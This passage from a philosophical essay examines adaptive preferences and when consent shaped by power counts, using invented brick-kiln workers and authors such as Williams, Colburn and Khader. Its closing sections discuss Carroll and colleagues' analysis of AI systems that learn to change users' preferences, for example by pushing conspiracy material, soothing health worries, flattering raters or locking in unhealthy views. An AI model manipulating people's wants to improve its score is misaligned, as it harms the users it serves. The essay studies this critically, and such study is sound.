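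Williams therefore added what he called the critical theory principle, which says that acceptance of a justification does not count if it "has been produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified" (quoted in Prinz and Rossi, 2017, *Political Realism as Ideology Critique*).

A longer version, which Williams published in 2002, applies to any two groups in a society where one has more power than the other. If the powerful at least profess a story in which this inequality is as it should be, the weak generally accept the story, and the basic cause of their acceptance is the power of the strong, then the acceptance does not make the arrangement legitimate, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust. The powerful need not be lying, and Williams was more interested in cases where both sides believe the story. The weak may grumble a good deal, provided that they mostly accept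 the story and bring up their children to accept it.

The powerful party here is whoever holds a certain position, who may not be the person who did the shaping. Suppose Radha's employer sells the kiln to a cousin who has never heard of the lessons and has influenced nobody. Radha still accepts the owner's right to set her wage because of how an earlier owner used his position, so her acceptance cannot justify the position now. The cousin is not to blame for the lessons, but once he finds out about them he can hardly keep citing her contentment.

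Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power. He suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. The answer depends on what else they believe at the time. If we hold the rest of their beliefs fixed, almost anything will survive, but if we substitute an outsider's beliefs, we learn only what the outsider thinks. Williams imagined people starting from their own beliefs and working through a series of reflections. Applied to Radha, they would go roughly as follows:

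1. She believes that it is right for women to carry bricks for four rupees while men mould them for eight.
2. She realises that she believes this only because her teachers taught her to, and that they belong to the owner's side.
3. She asks what puts the teachers in a position to know. Their authority comes from the arrangement they are defending, so it is sound only if the arrangement is already just.
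4. She sees that there is a perfectly good explanation of why the teachers believe and teach this, and that it would hold even if the arrangement were unjust.

Radha now has no reason to accept the arrangement on the teachers' word. She has always known that the owner is better off than she is, and nothing she has learned explains why he should be. Williams concluded that such an arrangement was unjust even while people accepted it. But the four steps show only that Radha has no reason to think the arrangement just, which is weaker than having a reason to think it unjust. Williams's conclusion also requires the premise that power over other people must be justified. This is a substantial premise, though most people would probably grant it.

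### All upbringing involves power

An obvious difficulty is that children learn almost everything from people who have power over them. Newey points out that schools teach habits of obedience all day, and that a belief in Boyle's law about the pressure and volume of gases is no worse if a teacher forced it on a pupil.

Williams answered that a pupil who learns a law of physics also learns, at least in outline, how somebody could find out whether it is true. He added that people would have no obvious reason to teach it unless it had a good chance of being true. Neither point holds for what Radha's teachers told her about women's work. Williams did not claim that good teaching is free of power, and even described much of it as a benign form of seduction. Beliefs that began in compulsory schooling can pass his test if they have some other support once the pupil understands how she got them.

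Newey also thinks the test gives no clear answer. Suppose the state indoctrinated a man when he was young and he now supports it. Without the indoctrination, he might have led many different lives, opposing the state in some and supporting it in others. It is better to ask what he would think if he learned the truth about his schooling, because then we don't have to invent another childhood for him. But what he concludes may well depend on who tells him and how. Newey expects people's existing political views to largely determine whether they think a regime has won genuine acceptance.

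Newey's doubt is reasonable when the question is whether a whole society is legitimate. It has less force when an employer paid for particular lessons, because somebody could come close to carrying out the test. They could tell the carriers that the employer paid for the lessons and why, give them time to talk it over, and ask again about the wage.

### A true belief from a suspect source

Suppose the teachers also told Radha that the kiln can't afford to pay more than four rupees. They may have been right, and finding out who paid them does not make the claim false. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy.

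The principle avoids the fallacy if we take it to show that the teachers' word is not a good enough reason for the belief, whether or not the belief is true. Rossi (2024) argues in *Critical Responsiveness* that the powerful should not shape a culture in ways that make them judges in their own affairs. If a patriarchal family has taught its children that "father knows best", the children's agreement is not a reliable sign that he does. Rossi presents this as a point about evidence, without relying on the claim that the father treats them unfairly.

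Radha could ask to see the kiln's accounts. If they showed that the owner barely broke even, she might accept four rupees again, and this time her acceptance would count, because it would rest on the accounts rather than on his influence. But I supposed earlier that her work was worth ten rupees to him, so the accounts would show a clear profit.

### Aytac's objection

Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that Williams's principle concerns knowledge and is not strictly tied to domination. It rules out a kind of circular reasoning, in which people trust the powerful because the powerful have taught them to. Williams wanted the principle to detect subtle coercion, but Aytac thinks people can reason this way without being coerced.

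In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. The remaining people, the insiders, come to see her as one of their own and accept her rule for that reason. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the division into groups is trivial, so it would not be surprising if state discrimination had this effect. The insiders' acceptance fails Williams's test because the ruler's power produced it. But she exercised that power over the outsiders, not the insiders. Aytac compares this to a police officer arresting a violent man. Another citizen then feels safer, goes out later at night and perhaps becomes careless. The officer's use of force has influenced her without coercing her.

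Even if the ruler has deprived the insiders of an unbiased view, Aytac argues, this isn't enough for domination. Domination also requires an imbalance, as when a censor knows what he is hiding from his readers. The ruler may be as biased as the insiders, and then she has no such advantage over them.

There may be people like this at Meena's kiln. Suppose the men who mould bricks think the pay scale is fair, mainly because the owner has always put them above the women. His treatment of the women has led the men to accept the scale, though he has not threatened or deceived them.

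Aytac suggests narrowing the principle so that acceptance fails to count only if the power in question was its sole cause and was also exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people who accepted. This version would still discount acceptance produced by censorship, since a government that intimidates newspapers also limits what readers can find out, but it would count the moulders' acceptance again.

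Whether that is an improvement depends on what we want to know. Aytac confines the argument to the legitimacy of state power and notes that Williams's 2002 version seems to have a wider scope. Aytac is right that the moulders' acceptance of the pay scale doesn't show whether the owner dominates them. But the moulders are poor judges of whether the pay scale is fair, so Williams's original principle rightly discounts their opinion on that question. Someone who uses the principle to assess a deal can therefore agree with Aytac about what kind of principle it is and still keep the original wording.

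Prinz and Rossi suspect Williams of bringing morality into the test. He called arrangements that fail it unjust and hoped it would help people to the basic freedom of "not being in the power of another", which looks like a moral ideal of autonomy. The charge is awkward for Williams because he wanted standards for politics that did not depend on a prior moral theory. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends him against critics who say he tacitly relied on moral claims. The charge is less of a problem for anyone who already thinks valid consent is partly a moral matter.

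### Influence that works only while hidden

Williams's test is about beliefs, and a want may survive it more easily than a belief would. Radha can ask what authority her teachers had for saying that women should carry bricks. But if they have taught her to enjoy a quiet life, she may still enjoy it after she learns why they did so, since she doesn't need anyone's authority to enjoy something.

*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) gives an account that also covers wants. Colburn takes autonomy to be deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and he argues that covert influence undermines it. He calls an influence covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as she is unaware of it. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people leave their seats wanting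 some. They think they want it because ice-cream is nice. If the manager told them about the frames, some might lose the desire and others might keep it for reasons of their own, but the frames would no longer be the whole explanation.

For Colburn, an influence is covert only if it depends on staying hidden. Being unaware of it is not enough, since hardly anyone consciously decides to want food or sleep, and Colburn sees no threat to autonomy there. This condition also lets him distinguish the fox from Elster's Stoic, who knows that she is training herself out of a desire. The fox thinks the grapes are sour because he failed to reach them, and he could not go on thinking so for that reason if he recognized it.

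On this account, Leela's contentment may be as defective as Radha's. If she thinks four rupees is plenty, but would stop thinking so if she saw that she had merely got used to having nothing, then the explanation for her contentment is covert, even though nobody hid it from her. An employer who openly persuaded his workers to want less, and told them how much he would save, would not be influencing them covertly.

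Bruckner (2011) argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn fails to show anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. Colburn's argument is open to doubt. A man may become a doctor out of a rivalry with his brother that he could never admit to, but after thirty years it would be odd to conclude that his devotion to medicine is not really his own.

The accounts disagree about whose acceptance to discount:

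| Reason for discounting acceptance | Leela (scarcity) | Meena (closed jobs) | Radha (paid lessons) | The moulders (favoured by the owner) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enoch: injustice to the person shaped her preference | No | Yes | Only if the lessons wrong her | No |
| Williams: the power being justified produced the acceptance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aytac: that power was the sole cause and was exercised over the person | No | Yes, if nothing else contributed | Yes, if nothing else contributed | No |
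| Colburn: the influence works only while hidden | Probably | Probably | If she would reject the lessons on learning their purpose | Probably |

Colburn's account seems better suited to judging whether a want is fully a person's own, and Williams's to judging what her consent permits the other party to do. Leela's want may not be fully her own, but her employer did not cause that, so he is responsible only for the wage.

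### Parfit's imposed addiction

Radha's employer might reply that he gives her what she wants, wherever the want came from. An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) counts against this reply. Parfit supposes that he will make you addicted to a drug. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for an injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The injection gives no pleasure and has no bad effects. Parfit will supply as much of the drug as you need, so you will satisfy a powerful desire every day for the rest of your life.

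Almost nobody would think Parfit was doing you a great favour, though he would be if a life went better with every desire that the person satisfied. You would at best be no worse off, with the added nuisance of the injections.

Now suppose he charges for the drug. Each morning you would pay up to 30 rupees to avoid the pain, and he asks for 20. You accept willingly, and you are better off by the equivalent of 10 rupees than if you went without. Compared with before he made you an addict, you are 20 rupees worse off every day. He has profited by worsening your disagreement point, although he did it by changing something in your mind.

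Parfit tells you everything in advance, so nothing in the example is covert. This seems to be a problem for Colburn (2015), who proposes in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* that satisfying a preference makes a life go better if and only if the preference has no covert explanation. By that test, each injection would apparently be a benefit. Colburn might answer that a craving is not a preference of the relevant kind, but then whether satisfying a preference is worthwhile depends on more than the lack of a covert explanation.

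Satisfying an implanted want may still benefit someone in other cases. A good music teacher gives her pupils a new desire to play, and their lives may be much better for it. Parfit suggested looking at people's preferences about whole stretches of their lives instead of adding up separate desires. Most people would choose a life with music over one without it, and would not choose the addiction. But if the supplier could also make people prefer the addicted life as a whole, this test would be no more reliable than the others. We would have to use the preferences they had before he began.

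### Adaptation and ingratiation

Philip Pettit, who defends a republican theory of freedom, cares less about what people want than about who has power over them. *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) builds on an argument by Isaiah Berlin, who pictured a person's options as doors. If you were free whenever the door you wanted to use was open, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want to stay in his cell. Berlin thought this absurd and concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open, including those you don't want to use. Elster's measure of freedom gives a similar result.

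Pettit extends the argument by imagining a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors whenever he likes. If freedom required only open doors, you could free yourself by flattering him until he left them all open. Pettit finds this as absurd as freeing yourself by adapting your preferences. He concludes that you are free only if no doorkeeper has the power to interfere with you at will.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view Pettit attacks, reply that they can explain what is wrong with flattery without changing the definition of freedom. Someone who has to flatter the doorkeeper can't both go through the door and be rude to him. She has fewer combinations of actions open to her, so she is less free even if freedom is only the absence of interference. Their reply seems good where the doorkeeper would really punish rudeness. They and Pettit disagree mainly about a doorkeeper so good-natured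 that he would never shut a door on anyone.

Either view helps explain why praise from a weaker party can be hard to interpret. Suppose Meena's employer finally lets one woman learn moulding, and he picks someone who laughs at his jokes and never mentions wages. Her pay doubles to eight rupees, and she tells visitors that he is a fair man. She may believe it, but she would have a reason to say it even if she didn't, because she keeps the job only as long as he likes her.

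On Pettit's view, an employer's power can also be objectionable when he has not shaped anyone's wants. Aytac notes that Williams seems to have thought of domination as something the powerful actually do, whereas republicans think it is enough that they could do it. Leela's employer has taught her nothing and closed no jobs to her. But if he can dismiss her whenever she annoys him, and there is no other work in the valley, she has to keep him happy too.

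## When may anyone discount another person's yes?

Someone has to decide that a woman's contentment doesn't count because of how she came by it, and that person is usually richer and better educated than she is and has probably never carried bricks for a living. Meena, whose employer has never let women learn moulding, sincerely says that four rupees a day is enough. An official who replies that she only thinks so because the owner shut her out may be right about the cause. But he is also claiming to know better than she does what is good for her, as the owner may well have done before him.

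*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) describes critics who accuse capability theorists of treating women in poor countries this way. It also describes an apparent circularity in Nussbaum's method. She hopes that people from many cultures can agree on a list of central capabilities, but only people with reliable preferences get a say. On her account, a preference is reliable only if it favours the things on the list, so anyone who sincerely disagrees with the list loses her say over what goes on it.

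### Disabled people's reports of good lives

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes pressed a similar charge on behalf of disabled people in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). A physically disabled woman seems by definition to lack something on Nussbaum's list, such as bodily health. If she says she likes her life as it is, she prefers what the list ranks as worse, and she has fewer options than other people. Nussbaum would apparently have to treat her satisfaction as a way of coping, and ignore it. Barnes herself holds what Gould (2022), in *Why Intellectual Disability is Not Mere Difference*, calls the mere difference view: physical and sensory disabilities do not by themselves make a person worse off overall, and any harm to welfare comes from social injustice. (Gould argues that this is not true of intellectual disability.)

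Yancey argues that we should believe someone whenever we recognize that she is in a position to know what she is telling us, unless we have a specific reason for doubt. People normally know best how their own lives feel to them, so the doubter has to give that reason, and mentioning adaptive preferences or low expectations isn't always enough. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that neither of the usual accounts of adaptive preferences supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

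Even if we trust people's testimony, we still have to decide what it is evidence for. Kazez (2016) quotes a passage in which Barnes describes disabled people who go on pride marches and make art about disability. Barnes wants readers to believe them. Kazez objects that these people are saying their disabilities are good, whereas Barnes concludes only that disability is neutral, so even Barnes interprets the testimony instead of repeating it. A blind woman knows better than anyone whether she values her life, but she is not obviously an authority on how blindness affects other people, or on how her own life would have gone if she could see.

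Meena can tell us in the same way whether four rupees keeps her content. But whether four rupees is a fair wage depends partly on facts she may not know, such as that her work is worth ten to the owner. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* uses a distinction of this kind to answer Barnes. A preference is *well-being adaptive* if the person formed it irrationally and it is a poor guide to her own interests. It is *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what she is entitled to, even if she formed it sensibly. A widow near Calcutta who fed her children before herself may have cared more about them than about her own health, or may have counted on them to support her later. She was not fooling herself, but her satisfaction with poor health did not justify sending the doctors to the widowers first.

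Anyone who thinks that people's interests directly determine what they are owed can't draw this distinction. For everyone else, it makes discounting a person's yes much less insulting. An official can tell Meena that her contentment is a sensible response to her situation but doesn't settle what the owner should pay her.

### Good reasons to want less

Suppose Meena badly wanted to learn moulding when she was young. She asked twice without success and was miserable, and after a few years she gave up the wish. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks people in her position are often right to give up such a wish. The Stoics and Epicureans taught that happiness is closely related to having wants one can fulfil, so it is unwise to keep a want that only brings frustration. Breakey calls giving up such a want *Hellenistic adaptation*, whether the person does it deliberately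 or almost without noticing.

Several other changes look much the same from outside. If Meena still wanted to mould but had concluded that her wants don't matter, she would be resigned. If she wanted to but had come to think it wrong for a woman, she would have changed her moral beliefs and kept the desire. If she had decided that moulding is bad work for anybody, she would resemble the fox. Or she might have worked up a scorn for moulders that would vanish if the owner offered to train her. Breakey thinks the cases Sen and Nussbaum worry about are mostly resignation and moral indoctrination. Vasanti, for instance, hated the violence and put up with it, which is close to Baber's reading of her.

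A year earlier, Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) similarly argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test, which Breakey quotes, is whether the person would endorse the preference if she examined it. How she acquired it matters less. Meena passes if, on reflection, she is glad she stopped longing for a job she could not get. Breakey expects most people to pass, because most people want to be happy, but makes an exception for those who were wrong about their opportunities. If a kiln across the river had been training women all along, Meena might wish she had never given up.

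*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* is more critical of adaptation, arguing that some people who adapt mistakenly change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. Meena might once have used "a good job" to mean one that pays well and spares her back, and now use it to mean one where nobody shouts at her. She can then truthfully say that carrying is a good job, and may still say so after long reflection, because she is reflecting with the new meaning. Bruckner's test would detect the change only if she remembered what she used to mean.

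If she passes anyway, her preference is her own and other people should take it seriously, but we can't infer from that what the owner should pay. Breakey describes Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game, and stopping her from playing would do her real harm. It would be strange to conclude from this that her parents were entitled to her prize money.

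Breakey also argues that adaptation can protect people from the powerful. Epictetus taught that anyone who can give or withhold what you want is your master, and that you become free by wanting nothing, and avoiding nothing, that depends on other people. This sounds much like Berlin's prisoner, who frees himself by learning to like his cell. Adaptation might still protect a complete Stoic, who would not care whether the owner dismissed her and so could refuse any offer. But Meena has only stopped wanting the fifth rupee. She still needs the other four to eat, so the owner gets her work cheaply and has as much power over her as before.

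### The same want without the adaptation

Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, this cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. It takes no position on whether the examples are problematic.

We can test this by imagining a colleague of Meena's, Asha, who has never wanted to mould or to earn more than four rupees. She is like that by temperament and would have felt the same if the owner had always trained women, so her preference is not adaptive. But if four rupees leaves both women short of food, it is as bad for Asha as for Meena, and if the wage is unfair because the owner could easily pay nine, it is unfair to both. We get these verdicts from a theory of what is good for people, or of what they are owed, without asking how either woman came to want so little. The man who gave up on professional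 basketball, on the other hand, did adapt his preference, and hardly anyone sees a problem with that.

The cause of a worker's contentment does seem to matter when her employer cites that contentment in his defence. But Leela adapted as much as Meena did, so the objection to Meena's employer is that he closed the jobs, and Dorsey could accept this without giving adaptation a larger role. The concept is still useful as a warning, because people who have adapted seldom complain, but a criticism of the wage needs a further reason.

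Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. The argument relies on transformative experiences, which change the person who has them. Suppose Meena could have gone to another kiln at twenty and learned to mould. She stayed, and by fifty she has come to like a settled routine and the company of the other carriers. A move to moulding might now make her miserable, so carrying may be better for her now. But at twenty, before either life had changed her, moulding would have been the better choice.

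If that is right, nobody should push Meena into moulding at fifty, but the owner still can't cite her as a reason to keep moulding work from a girl who starts tomorrow. The argument is harder to apply to her pay. Thirty years at a kiln can change someone so that carrying is better for her than moulding, but they are unlikely to make four rupees better for her than nine, because money is useful for almost anything she may have come to want.

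### Asking the person

Khader's definition, which Robeyns preferred to Nussbaum's, gives more direct guidance on how to treat people. It requires bad conditions, a conflict with basic flourishing, and a preference that "people might be persuaded to transform" after scrutinizing it and experiencing better conditions (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*).

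An official can find out from his desk that four rupees doesn't buy enough food and that the kiln never trained women, but to find out what Meena would want after a year of better meals, he has to talk to her, and ideally improve her conditions first. Khader keeps the idea of flourishing vague on purpose, so that outsiders and the women concerned have to work out the details together. She also denies that people with adaptive preferences lack reason or autonomy, which removes the usual excuse for deciding on their behalf.

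Khader's definition picks out only preferences that go with deprivation, so it can miss someone who is adequately fed but badly underpaid. If four rupees does buy Meena enough food and keeps her healthy, her contentment may not conflict with basic flourishing, and then it is not adaptive in Khader's sense. The owner would still be keeping six of the ten rupees her work is worth.

Khader also lists three mistakes that outsiders make. They treat a choice between bad options as a person's considered preference. They overlook trade-offs, as when a woman risks HIV because she would lose her income and safety if she refused her husband. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* uses as its main example a teenage girl who accepts the marriage her parents propose, because girls who finish school can't find decent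 jobs and marriage offers some security. She may dream of a career and still judge correctly that holding out for one is too risky. Policymakers who assume that such girls don't know their own interests have tried to raise their educational aspirations while ignoring what the girls said about jobs. Others have denied small loans to girls who leave school.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is not fully persuaded by Khader. Khader allows that some people with adaptive preferences choose rationally, and says that in those cases outsiders should change only the conditions. The reviewer asks why we should then call the preferences adaptive, since they seem to be ordinary preferences held under bad conditions. Khader also admits that some people, even after discussion, don't prefer to flourish. The reviewer suggests looking at how such preferences help keep other people oppressed.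 At a kiln this effect may be considerable, since an owner who makes everybody the same offer can offer less when more of the women will accept less.

### Discounting a yes and overriding it

Much of this dispute comes from confusing discounting a person's yes with overriding it. An official *discounts* Meena's yes if he refuses to let the owner cite it as proof that four rupees is a fair wage. The owner then needs a better argument, such as a set of accounts, but Meena can keep working for that wage. The official *overrides* her yes if he forbids her to work for four rupees, which limits the weaker party's choices rather than the stronger party's claims.

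Most of the philosophers discussed here could accept discounting a person's yes; they worry mainly about overriding it. Breakey, who views adaptation as favourably as anyone, says that adapted preferences give a person good reasons to grant or withhold consent to what happens to her, but are poor reasons for allocating resources or opportunities to others. On this view, Meena's agreement lets the owner employ her at four rupees but doesn't justify keeping her daughter out of moulding.

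In Radha's case, it seems wrong to let her employer rely on her agreement even as permission, because he paid for the lessons that made her content. But it also seems wrong to send her home without a wage. The law often deals with fraud by giving the victim the choice. A deceived buyer can usually cancel the purchase or keep it, but the seller cannot cancel. A similar rule could leave Radha free to keep the job or renegotiate her wage, without letting her employer hold her to the wage she agreed to.

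But discounting can itself do harm, even if nobody forbids anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the assumption that disabled people are badly off has contributed to denying life-saving treatment to infants with certain conditions, and to health-care priorities that give disabled lives a lower value. An official who doubts Meena's contentment concludes that she should get more, but one who doubts a disabled man's contentment may conclude that saving his life matters less. It seems reasonable to demand much stronger evidence when discounting what someone says would leave them with less.

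The owner can also exploit the discount by arguing that if Meena's yes is unreliable, so is her objection to longer hours. Khader warns that people already tend to see the oppressed as unreliable witnesses, and a general claim that Meena doesn't know her own mind would make this worse. The official can avoid this by claiming only that her contentment is poor evidence for the wage because the owner's conduct produced it. The owner did nothing to make her dislike longer hours, so there is no such reason to doubt her when she complains about them.

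### When the owner can do without her

Discounting someone's yes becomes overriding it if the stronger party responds by withdrawing from the bargain. Meena's work is worth ten rupees a day to the owner, so he makes six when he pays her four. Suppose an ox cart could do the same work for five rupees a day, leaving him five. If the official orders him to pay Meena four and a half, he still makes more by employing her, so she keeps her job and gains half a rupee a day. If the order is for six, he buys the cart and she gets nothing, although her work is still worth more than that wage.

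The same thing can happen without an order. Suppose a tribunal may examine the deal later and, if it finds that Meena's agreement should not count, make the owner pay nine rupees for every day she has worked. If the chance of this is *q*, his expected profit from employing her is 6 − 5*q* rupees a day, so the cart is the better choice once *q* is greater than one in five. Nobody has forbidden Meena anything, and the tribunal's members can truthfully say they only declined to take her yes at face value. But she has lost the ability to make an agreement that others can rely on, which was worth something to her. Shopkeepers are wary of giving children credit for much the same reason. An owner who wanted to avoid the tribunal might also prefer to hire people whose consent nobody would question, who are unlikely to be the poorest.

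Public criticism of the kiln, even on Meena's behalf, may be enough to put her out of work. A builder in the city might read that the kiln pays women four rupees and buy his bricks elsewhere.

In her essay, Khader suggests that taking away a bad option such as early marriage may make sense only if something else replaces it and the girl herself recognizes the replacement as realistic. For Meena, this might mean that another job at five rupees should exist, and that she should believe in it, before anyone puts her present one at risk.

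The warning that the job is at risk will usually come from the owner, though, who has every reason to exaggerate. If the cart would cost him eight rupees a day, he would rather pay Meena six than buy it, whatever he told the official. An official who believes every such warning will leave her on four rupees, but she may lose the job if he ignores them all, so he could start by finding out what a cart costs.

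## Why might an AI system change what people want instead of providing it?

An employer whose workers are unhappy with four rupees can pay them more or make four seem enough. Radha's employer did the second, which took a school and many years. An AI system that could alter minds directly would find this much easier.

### The Superhappies' terms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate points about ethics and rational conduct. In this novella, a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and die in agony over several days. The Superhappies have given up pain and want everyone else to do the same. The Superhappies' technology is so far ahead that the human crew sees no hope of holding them off.

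The Superhappies propose to merge the values of the three species, "providing compensation for all changes demanded". The Babyeaters may eat their children only before the children become conscious. Humans and Babyeaters must give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, humans and Superhappies will adopt a Babyeater value by having extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they would become conscious. The Superhappies will also change to suit humans, by wanting more complex pleasures, making art that humans like and acquiring a sense of humour.

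This offer is more even-handed than most from a much stronger party. The human commander, Akon, thinks the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms even without their advantage in power. But the Superhappies expect to have to force the changes on the Babyeaters, and when one of the human crew says no, another doubts that refusing is an option. Commenters on *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter that contains the terms, disagreed about them. One could not think of a better solution. Another called the deal preposterously one-sided, arguing that alien art and jokes are worth almost nothing to humans. A third suggested switching pain off by default but letting anyone switch it back on, which would at least have let people reconsider.

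In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, the crew blows up a star to cut off the aliens' route to Earth, knowing that this will kill most of the fifteen billion people who live around it. In the other, humanity submits, and the last line is that Akon lived happily ever after. Many people kill themselves before this happens, and some parents kill their children too. Akon expects that once the survivors are closer to the Superhappy point of view, they will regret those deaths far more, and will also regret that nobody ate the infants' bodies.

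If somebody surveyed these altered humans, they would say they were happy, and they would probably be right, which counts for something. But they would also approve of eating infants, and presumably of almost anything else the Superhappies had chosen to build into them, so we can't use their approval to judge whether humanity got good terms. Akon accepted the offer before anyone had altered him, so he judged it by human standards, but he was answering a power he could not resist. After the change, nobody needs to be afraid, but people judge by standards the Superhappies chose.

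### How a score can reward influence

The Superhappies change people out of moral conviction, but an AI system with no convictions could do something similar because of how its developers score it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant soothes her and orders the fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

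Engineers often describe a system of this kind as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores the step. Training looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score over a *horizon* of *H* steps.

Carroll and colleagues add a term, *θ*, for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the system's actions can change *θ* as well as *s*. The same person may therefore give the same action different scores at different times, so somebody has to decide which *θ*'s reward function to use.

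One natural choice is to have the person score each step by what she wants at that step. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly do this, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. The total score is the sum of *R*<sub>θₜ</sub>(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), where *θ*ₜ is the person's cognitive state at step *t*.

In the main example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. If inaction scores 0, exposing Bob at every one of *H* steps scores a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2).

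The system loses 100 by influencing Bob if the horizon is one step, breaks even over two steps, gains 100 over three, and gains 800 over ten. Influencing him benefits the system only if the horizon is longer than two steps, because it needs the second step to recover what it loses in the first.

The figure of 800 combines scores from Bob before and after he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob would give the policy −1,000 over all ten steps, since he doesn't want the material even if he comes to like it. The conspiracy theorist would give it +1,000. Carroll and colleagues call this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

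Whether the original Bob is right depends on more than the numbers. The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and we would probably side with her later self. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that the influence can seem desirable when a different story is attached to the same mathematics. Nussbaum had a similar doubt about formal tests when she compared videos that make women bolder with imaginary ones that teach them to hide.

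### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a result more general than Bob's case, for a person with two possible cognitive states, where the system can move her from the first to the second but never back. Suppose the system can earn a higher long-run average score per step after the change than it ever could without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises the real-time total will change her. Any loss of score from making the change happens only once, while the gain from the higher average keeps accumulating until the horizon.

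This suggests using a short horizon, which rules out some kinds of influence, since a system that plans only two steps ahead cannot learn a scheme that takes ten. But short horizons encourage other kinds. For example, clickbait gets more clicks now but later leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A system with a one-step horizon always chooses it, whereas one that looks further ahead accounts for the lost trust and stops. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. So the best horizon depends on whether the harms of influence arrive before or after its benefits, and in Bob's case the later score records no harm.

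### Eight answers to the question of whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might give a system. Each objective scores the system by different preferences, and each fails in at least one of their examples.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The system gains by moving her to a state in which she gives higher scores |
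| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | The system may hold her to them after she would have changed her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on her natural development, and the system may still influence her |
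| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, but the system must leave the course of her preferences as it would have been | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system can do less for her |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it may still change her |
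| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | It may permit nothing except inaction |

Developers already use methods similar to several of these. For instance, they commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. Unless developers take special measures, a chatbot may learn to win the comparison by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

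Some of the resemblances are loose. Carroll and colleagues also treat the same training method as an example of myopic reward, since each answer may be scored on its own. Their examples are very simple, and they assume that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences will change. This assumption is fair for their purpose, because if no objective works when the designer knows everything about people's preferences, learning more about them won't solve the problem.

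### Lock-in

Initial reward seems to remove a system's incentive to manufacture consent, because the system gets no credit for satisfying preferences it has created. This works in Bob's case if he starts in his natural state. The system then does nothing, as he would want.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when his preferences are recorded, the system will feed him conspiracy theories at every step. If he loses interest one day, it will win him back, even though by then he would rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because he will probably give the same answer after the system has kept him in the same state for a year. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot for a man named Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot learns his preferences, it may keep encouraging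 them after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Serving a person's initial preferences can even turn the person against them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will dislike the life once he lives it. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him at it, even though his new preferences rate every further step at −10.

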